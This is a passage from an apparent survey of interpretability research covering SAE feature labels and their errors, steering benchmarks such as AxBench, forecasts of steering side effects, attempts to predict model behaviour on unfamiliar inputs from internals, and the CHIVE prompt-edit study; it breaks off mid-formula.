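In the easier task, participants scored 10 points higher with the photographs than with the artificial images, and they also answered faster and more confidently. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was 19 points. Experts on this kind of network did no better than lay people, and units that look especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

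These high scores are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues chose the photographs to test how well people could do under the best conditions. One of the two photographs activated the unit about as strongly as any in the dataset, and the other about as weakly.

In the harder task, people without examples were right 60% of the time because they could guess from the photograph alone. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time. People shown examples of any kind were right about 67% of the time, only about 7 points better than people without examples and 4 points better than this simple rule. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers. Seeing what a unit responds to lets people recognise another extreme case, but it helps them little in saying which part of the image matters.

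Both experiments used a single network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended this kind of test to nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. The project released its data to help others replace the human participants with automated measures.

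### Scoring a label automatically

Researchers who work with language models needed automation even more, because an SAE can have millions of features. The standard approach goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in 2023. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label. A model then uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of some other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted activations *p* and true activations *a*, where *p̄* and *ā* are their averages:

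*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the true values, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

This is a forward simulation of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, with a language model as the forecaster. As in their version, the score depends on the test cases. Suppose a feature has the label "references to coffee" but really responds to the letters "coff". On a sample with the words "coffee", "coffee", "bread" and "river", the model uses the label to predict activations of 10, 10, 0 and 0. These match the true values, so the score is 1. If the sample also includes "coffin", the model predicts 0 for a true value of 10, and the score falls to 0.67. "Coffin" is rare in ordinary text, so a random sample would probably miss the error.

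Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. A vague label may be enough to separate the passages that activate a feature most from random ones, while a very specific label may miss passages that activate it moderately. Alternatively, a language model can write new text about the concept to test whether the feature activates, but a label that is too narrow can still pass this test. They conclude that there is no agreed method and the choice should depend on what the labels are for.

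### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

The coffee feature above is a real example from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which examined publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. There is one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had written the feature labels, some of which were inaccurate.

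| Label | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Words about coffee in English, German and Japanese |
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
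| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Over 96% of all words and word parts |

Some of these features are understandable, and only the label is wrong. "Words that contain the letters *coff*" would be a good label for the second one. But it's hard to think of any short description that would fit the climate-change feature.

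Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish between similar features. One layer has five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, while random guessing would get one right on average. Three features in other layers share the label "references to coffee" but respond to different words and have different effects when turned up.

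The results show that someone reading a label can't tell whether it is correct, but they can't be used to estimate what share of labels is wrong, because the researchers chose their examples by hand.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A label that accurately describes when a feature is active can still be a poor guide to what happens when someone turns the feature up. For example, a feature that responds to coffee might record that the text has mentioned coffee without making the model more likely to mention it again. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, use Wattenberg and Viégas's term "predict/control discrepancy" for this problem, where the features that researchers use to predict a behaviour often aren't good for steering it.

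One result from Bhalla and colleagues illustrates the discrepancy, although they did not set out to prove it. They tried to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga, snow and San Francisco, while continuing open-ended prompts. They trained a probe for each topic, and every probe distinguished sentences about its topic from other sentences with 100% accuracy, even on sentences it had not seen. But when they added the probes' directions to the activations, they had to make large changes before the model mentioned the topic reliably. They suspect that the probes had learned accidental patterns in their training sentences.

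SAE features had the same problem, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute mostly to bad labels. The most effective interpretability methods were the logit lens and a refined version called the tuned lens. With these, the models mentioned the topic in roughly 50% to 60% of cases while writing about as coherently as usual. Asking the models to talk about the topic worked better than any of the interpretability methods.

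The logit lens had an advantage in this test because its features are words in the model's vocabulary, and an attempt counted as a success if the word appeared in the next 30 tokens. But it could not be used for one of the harder targets, making the model write in French. The comparison also hints at why a feature that detects a concept well may not be good for controlling the model's output. The changes made with SAE features were somewhat similar in direction to those made with probes, and almost at right angles to those made with the two lenses, even when all of them worked. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAEs and probes mostly capture what is already in the text, while the lenses capture what the model is about to output.

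Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet that compares ways of estimating how much the output changes when a feature is switched off. How active the feature was proved a much worse guide than an estimate based on its connection to the output. They also quote a warning by Anthropic researchers that a feature with a label about discrimination can affect discriminatory output without making it reliably more or less common. Researchers could then predict the topic of the effect from the label, but not its direction.

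### Turning features up

Single examples of steering can be impressive. When Ronge and colleagues turned up the well-behaved coffee feature, Llama named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness made the model tell a melancholy story about the best thing that had ever happened to it.

Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Slightly turning up the feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took twice the strength to get tennis. A feature with a label about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. However, each result is a single continuation with a fixed random seed. Even a small disturbance can change which word the model picks, so the soccer answer may reveal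 little about the tennis feature.

*AxBench* (2025), a much larger test, compares SAE features with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2, a family of Google models with publicly available weights. Peng and colleagues report that four simple methods, including a logistic regression on the activations, were better than SAE features at detecting whether a text contains a concept. Prompting the model and retraining it on suitable examples both steered it better than SAE features did.

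In the steering test, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the user's instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so an answer that ignores the question can't make up for it by mentioning the concept constantly. In one example, a user asked how to say "good evening" in French while an "alcohol" feature was turned up. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer got 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other two scores, which gives 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. In another example, a user asked about Montgomery, Alabama, while a "China" feature was turned up. The model recommended sights in Beijing, and its answer scored 0.

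Results like these damaged the reputation of SAEs, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give them lower priority. Peng and colleagues think people had been using SAEs for the wrong job. In their view, other tools are better for detecting or adding a known concept, but SAEs can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for. This is a reasonable defence, but researchers learn of a suggested concept through its label, which may be wrong.

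### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs, partly because of its labels. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had attached to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts.

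To measure the match, they treated each feature as a classifier that predicts the tag when the feature is active on more than a certain share of the words. They counted correct detections (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*) and misses (*FN*), and calculated

*F* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *w* × *FP* + *FN*)

The weight *w* adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. They chose this penalty because people often leave out tags that would fit, which makes many correct detections look like false alarms. The strict penalty favours features that respond only when a post is mainly about the topic.

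The researchers kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site, after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output. At several sites, the selected features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that AxBench uses as a reference. Prompting was better overall, but SAE features nearly matched it on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears.

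Removing the check on whether a feature affects the output lowered the steering scores only modestly, even though the remaining steps look only at which texts activate the feature. When a feature matches a concept very closely, the texts that activate it seem to be a good guide to its effect on the output. Bad labels may therefore explain part of the gap between predicting and controlling.

This may not hold for SAE features in general. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and the method selected only a few dozen that matched popular topics. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so some of the improvement came from the choice of features rather than the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature, while AxBench had used one setting for all. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the method.

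The scoring also has errors. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" as a sentence about a horse, but the AI judge gave it a score of 0 for concept inclusion. Jørgensen and Hansen found in a small trial that students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the AI judge, but found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

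### Forecasting side effects

A feature that does what its label suggests may also do other things. Researchers normally find these side effects by turning the feature up on many texts and measuring what changes. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a statistical model could forecast them without using labels, from facts about the feature that take little compute to calculate beforehand.

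Duan studied 300 features in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, he added its direction to the activations at the last position of many short Wikipedia passages and measured two outcomes.

Stability is the degree to which the feature has the same effect in different passages. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the list of changes in the model's scores for every possible next word in passage *i*, and Δ̄ the average of these lists over *n* passages. Then

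stability = (1/*n*) × Σ cos(Δ*ᵢ*, Δ̄)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Another version ignores the sign, so a feature with exactly opposite effects in different passages still counts as stable.

Collateral is the number of other SAE features in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05. Duan usually divided it by the size of the change in the output, because otherwise a feature that does almost nothing would look selective.

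The predictors fall into four groups:

- geometry, such as how closely the feature's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours, which Duan calls crowding
- statistics about when and how strongly the feature is active
- how often it is active at the same time as other features
- its output footprint, meaning how strongly its direction would change the next-word scores if it acted on them directly

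One reason to expect these to work is that, for a small change, the effect on another feature is roughly proportional to the overlap between the direction added and the direction that feature is sensitive to. A feature in a crowded region overlaps with many others, so turning it up should disturb more of them.

Duan fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to four-fifths of the features and used it to predict the measurements for the rest. Duan then compared the predictions with the measurements by rank correlation, which is 1 if the regression puts all features in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The inputs to the regression in this table did not include how strongly a feature is normally active.

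| Model | Stability | Number of other features disturbed | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Output footprint for collateral, crowding for stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Size of the weights that detect the feature |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Output footprint for collateral, length of the feature's direction for stability |

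These moderate correlations can help researchers choose between features, but they are too weak for precise predictions about any one feature. Averaged over eight outcomes, the regression's correlation was 0.19 to 0.45 higher than that of a baseline using only how often a feature is active, and 0.18 to 0.39 higher than that of a baseline using only how strongly it is active. Both gains were smallest for Gemma. For the version of stability that ignores the sign, the forecasts for Gemma had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.03.

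Duan then used the forecasts to choose features. He used the regression to rank features it had not been fitted on. On new passages, he compared the features predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy, with 25 to 32 features in each group. Higher stability and lower collateral are better.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
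| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, using geometry alone. Its improvement in collateral was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The largest practical gain was in Llama, where the features chosen as clean had about a quarter less collateral. In Pythia, the clean features also had larger effects on the output, so the two groups were not quite comparable.

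Duan's forecasting procedure carried over between models, but Duan fitted a new regression for each one, and the most useful predictor varied. Using the procedure on a new model therefore requires first amplifying a few hundred features and measuring the results. Replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as large kept most of the predictive accuracy but changed which features were worth choosing. Selection then improved stability but not collateral, and only when it relied on the output footprint. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral faded when Duan doubled the steering strength, although the advantage in stability remained.

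Neither outcome directly measures what a user of steering would notice. Duan measured changes in next-word scores and in other features, but did not check whether the text got worse or whether a feature did what its label implies. A feature could score perfectly on both measures and still steer the text towards something unrelated to its label. The stability values for Gemma and Llama are also low in absolute terms, at around 0.2 even for the features that the regression picked as clean. Those features changed the output in quite different ways from one passage to another, and a label of a few words can hardly describe an effect that depends so much on context.

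## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input from internal structure

In steering tests, researchers alter a network to see what changes. Someone who wants to release a model unaltered needs to know how it will behave on inputs unlike any it has been tested on. Two models can give the same answers to every familiar input but differ on an unfamiliar one. In Turner's maze study, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner look the same as long as the cheese is in the corner. Researchers can't distinguish such models by testing them on familiar inputs, but they might be able to by examining the models' internals.

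Strings of brackets make a cleaner example. Suppose a network learns to label `(())` True and `((()` False. It may be counting, and answer True whenever a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Or it may be checking the nesting, and answer True only if every bracket also closes one that opened earlier. Write *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*. For a string of *n* brackets, the rules for answering True are

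counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

The rules give the same answer for both strings above but different answers for `())(`. The string has two brackets of each kind, so a counting network outputs True. A nesting network outputs False because the third bracket closes nothing (*o*(3) = 1 and *c*(3) = 2).

### 270 networks that agree on familiar strings

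In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings for which the two rules give the same label. They varied the number of layers and attention heads, the weight decay (a setting that keeps a network's weights small) and the random seeds. Every network labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They then gave each network 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network that only counts brackets would label all of these True, and one that checks nesting would label all of them False.

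The networks behaved very differently on these strings. Sixty-six labelled every string True. Only three labelled every string False, though 28 labelled at least 90% of them False. Another 18 followed a rule the researchers had not planned for, answering True if the first bracket was an opening one. That rule gets half of the familiar False strings wrong, so these networks can't have been using it on familiar strings, and tests on those strings would not have revealed it. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes changed the share of strings labelled False by more than 90 percentage points.

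### What the attention heads predicted

A transformer's attention mechanism consists of parts called attention heads. These networks produce their answer at a marker placed after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head divides the marker's attention among the brackets.

They call position *j* a violation if *o*(*j*) < *c*(*j*), meaning that the string has closed more brackets than it has opened by that point. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold on its attention separates the violations from the other positions, whether the violations get more attention or less. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four brackets 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30 of its attention, a threshold of 0.2 separates them. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of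 position.

A network that only counts does not need this information, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the test strings False, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32% of the networks that labelled most test strings False had no such head.

The team also tested three predictors on networks held out from the analysis: the rule about hierarchical heads, a statistical model using general statistics about attention, and a statistical model using only the training settings. The table shows their AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

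| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks chosen at random, the training settings predicted behaviour better than the internals did. The internals did better in the right-hand column, but the settings could hardly have beaten chance there. All the networks in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the only setting that still differs is the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule a network learned. The column does show that the internals still carry a moderate amount of information once depth and weight decay are fixed.

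Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance": moving the first auxiliary produces a question that begins with "Doesn't", while moving the main one produces a question that begins with "Does". They looked for attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

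Knowing whether a network has the head improves prediction only modestly. Fifty-nine networks had it, which implies that about 53 of the 79 followed the main-auxiliary rule. Predicting that rule for every network would therefore be right about 67% of the time, and using the head raises this to about 72%. The AUROC on held-out networks was 0.76. These networks differ essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings can't explain the result.

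### A pattern can predict a rule without producing it

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network follow the rule less. Li and colleagues tested this on the bracket networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so a network could in principle still follow the rule.

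The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the change. Their attention pattern indicated that a network followed the rule, but it had been making the network follow the rule less. Disabling one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

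According to the paper's appendix, the reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar test strings. When the researchers instead use behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, disabling either type of head tends to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings consistently favour violations on the test strings. So the experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while suppressing it, but not that the signal used for the forecasts usually did so. In the networks that form questions, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues call the reversal an existence proof, not a general result.

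They compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers. The link is useful for prediction even though dyeing someone's hair would not change the response.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether each of a language model's answers was correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the model's mechanism, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the task but lowered the model's accuracy.

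Both methods start from distributed alignment search, the best method in MIB's causal-variable track. They use it to look for the directions that carry a quantity, such as the country in a question about a city, based only on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.

Counterfactual simulation then tests whether a new prompt has produced that quantity in the usual way. Suppose Llama says that Cusco is in Peru. The researchers copy the "country" part of its activations into runs on *k* other prompts, about other cities. If the mechanism is working normally, those runs should now also answer "Peru". The score is

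(number of altered runs that give the answer the mechanism implies) / *k*

If 19 of 20 altered runs produce "Peru", the score is 0.95 and the original answer is probably right. If only 8 do, the score is 0.40 and the answer is more doubtful. Researchers can calculate the score without knowing the true answer. But the score only measures how clearly the model represents its answer, so a wrong answer could also score well.

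Value probing takes less compute. It trains a classifier to predict the quantity from the same directions, for example which country they represent, and uses the probability of the classifier's top prediction as the score.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer, and with ordinary probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC for one change to each task. For confidence, it shows the best result from four ways of calculating the score.

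| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe on the causal directions | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Which name isn't repeated? Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Example cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
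| Multiple-choice exam questions. Extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Pretend not to recognise passages from Harry Potter. Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings tested, but on unaltered prompts the ordinary probe beat it on three of the five tasks. On the price task, the probe's score fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627 when the currency sign changed.

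The performance of confidence scores also depended heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt for the country task contains one worked example, and one variation gave two, with both cities in the same country. When both example cities were in Vietnam, Llama was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. In the Harry Potter task, one version of the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.93 on longer passages but only 0.49 when the instructions were reworded. Someone choosing a version in advance could not have known this.

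Comparing the two probes is the fairest test of whether a causal role helps, because only the location changes. Moving the probe to the causal directions raised the score on the first three tasks and made no real difference on the last two. In those two tasks, the causal directions are also at the end of the prompt, so both probes read from the same place.

The method also depends heavily on what researchers already know. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from algebra to international law, they could use only the mechanism for picking an option from a list. Confidence was slightly better than counterfactual simulation on the unaltered version of that task.

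### Must a predictive feature be causal?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. As a general claim, this conflicts with the sign-matching heads, which were a sign of the nesting rule even though they worked against it. Their own results also show that a causal role isn't enough to make a feature a good predictor. Some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily whether its answer is right or wrong.

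The two studies conflict much less in what they measured. Li and colleagues compared many networks that came out of similar training to predict which rule a whole network follows. For this, a side effect of learning the nesting rule works as well as the mechanism itself, as long as the same training keeps producing both. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one network's answers are right. A side effect that accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts can easily stop doing so when the wording changes, so the part of the computation that produces the answer is likely to be a more reliable predictor. Neither group tested its method on the other's problem.

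Deciding what counts as a causal feature is also hard. In the bracket networks, forcing attention to be uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed behaviour on the test strings a lot. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar input. A researcher who ran the intervention on familiar strings alone would have concluded that attention patterns barely matter.

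Both approaches require something researchers usually lack. The first requires a large population of comparable models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs is already known, but a company that trains a large model has only a few versions of it. The second requires a known mechanism for the task, but it is more usable because knowing part of the mechanism was often enough.

### Larger models

A follow-up on two larger models partly supports the causal approach. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct, and tried to predict whether each yes-or-no verdict was right. They fitted predictors on one programming language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another, and did the same with two collections of programming problems.

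For Qwen, a probe on the causal directions was the best predictor when the language changed. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than the model's confidence achieved and on average 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method's. The probe was not consistently better on gpt-oss, and no method reliably predicted verdicts when the collection of problems changed. The 0.04 gain on Qwen is much smaller than most of the gains on Llama.

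Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from knowing which directions to read, and that copying activations into other runs added nothing. In the Llama study, copying activations was the strongest method and value probing was usually weaker. Campos and colleagues point out that an intervention can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use, so controlling the output doesn't prove that the model represents the quantity where the intervention was made.

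Internal signals may matter most when a model is confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes with several measures based on a model's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the output measures scored between 0.44 and 0.64 and probes between 0.80 and 0.94. On three ordinary question sets the difference nearly vanished, and Qwen2-7B's stated probability that its answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95. A model that has learned a misconception states it confidently, so its confidence is weak evidence that it is right.

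### The argument that one has to run the model

Some people doubt that looking inside a complex model can ever replace running it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted in late 2022, bases this doubt on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible in this sense, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every moment in between.

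The essay argues, roughly, that a very capable AI system interacting with the world would resemble an ecosystem more than a solar system. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are often irreducible, which is why it is so hard to predict what an invasive species will do. On this view, the most efficient way to predict what the AI system will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment, and data about its internals provide no shortcut. Simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only narrow ones. For example, evolutionary theory can predict that most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, but not most of their other traits.

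Readers raised several objections:

- Nobody can predict AlphaZero's chess moves without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. For safety, a coarse prediction such as whether a model is deceptive may be all that people need.
- The argument seems to prove too much. Humans are at least as complex, and people predict one another fairly well from their goals and habits.
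- Predictability is a matter of degree. Chemistry also uses simplified models, and they work far better in new conditions than those of ecology do.
- Running a model to find out whether it is deceptive means giving it a chance to deceive.

The author accepted much of this and narrowed the claim. The new version is that predictions from internal data rest on assumptions drawn from situations researchers have already seen, and that there is little reason to trust those assumptions in a new environment. This claim is more plausible and can be tested.

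The bracket networks are a counterexample to the strong version of the claim. One fact about a network's attention on familiar strings helped researchers predict how it would label a thousand unfamiliar ones without running it on them. But the prediction was coarse, which is consistent with the essay, and the networks had at most 153,000 parameters and no environment to interact with. A quarter of the sign-matching heads also behaved differently on the new strings, which gives the narrower claim some support. Predicting the labels this way saved no effort, because running such a network on a thousand strings takes almost no computing power. The method would be valuable only if nobody had the unfamiliar inputs yet, or if running the model on them were dangerous.

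Counterfactual simulation requires the model's answer to the new prompt before it can start, and then runs the model many more times, so it isn't evidence against the essay. It adds information about whether the answer is right, which the output alone doesn't show.

A competition planned for 2026 would test coarse predictions of this kind on much stronger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose giving entrants an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved correctly and a type of change to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Entrants would have to predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly. The organisers expect to use at least eight models and about 240 test cases, based on 30 secret problems.

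Štefánik and colleagues' early results don't favour using a model's internals. In trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty in the model's step-by-step reasoning was right 69% of the time. Both figures are rough, with a spread of 7 to 10 points between rounds of testing. Entrants may also use signals that don't involve the internals, so a winning entry won't necessarily be a success for interpretability. The team planned to publish the results in December 2026.

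## Predicting whether a change to the prompt will change the behaviour

Entrants in the planned mathematics competition would have to predict whether changing a problem would stop a model from solving it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a broader version of this task. They collected odd behaviours that language models show in ordinary conversations, and asked the agents to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how often each behaviour occurred. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, but none of the tools improved the predictions.

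Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the study avoids the main weakness of the auditing games. Its questions come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a procedure carried out almost entirely by language models.

### From an odd answer to a true-or-false claim

CHIVE has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Over 90% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot.
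2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 answers and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour in them is. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour appears in at least 30% of the answers, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent based on Opus 4.6 edits the prompt in various ways to find out what causes the behaviour. It runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the model produces 30 new answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to each one.
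4. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers kept investigations with an average score of at least 8.

In one investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and its range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma seems to have relied on the names `max` and `min` instead of doing the arithmetic.

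The predictors later see claims built from such experiments. Each claim states that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. If *p*₀ is the rate before the edit and *p*₁ the rate after it, the claim is

true if |*p*₁ − *p*₀| ≥ 50 points

false if |*p*₁ − *p*₀| ≤ 15 points

Karvonen and colleagues discard everything in between. With 30 answers, chance alone will typically shift the measured rate about 9 points away from a true rate of 50%, so the gap prevents most mislabelled claims. Applied to some of the `randomNum` experiments, the rule gives these results:

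| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | True |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% | Discarded |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Discarded |
| Add a comment that explains what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

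The agent also writes an explanation, but the researchers don't assume it is correct and score predictions only against the measured rates. In this case, the agent's report rejects the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning a bug to seem helpful, even though asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate.

Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are plausible because the agent selected each edit as promising enough to test. Another model describes each edit without access to its result, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

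Gemma's 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, which language models then filtered. The first filter removed claims from investigations with a vague explanation, such as that a particular mix of story elements led the model to choose a particular name. After this filter and a step that balanced true and false claims, 1,637 remained. The second filter had an agent redo each edit from its description and kept the 1,433 claims whose results were the same. The third removed claims whose edits changed more than one thing, leaving 1,294 claims, of which 682 were true.

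### How the predictors use the tools

In the main experiment, the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, then states the probability that the claim is true. The baseline is its score when it has only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it can also consult one tool up to five times.

One of the tools is an activation oracle, in this case a specially trained copy of the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt for the oracle that contains a few placeholder symbols and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, they add an activation from the model under study at each placeholder. If *h* is the oracle's own activation there and *v* is the one it has to interpret, the oracle continues with

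*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × (*v* / |*v*|)

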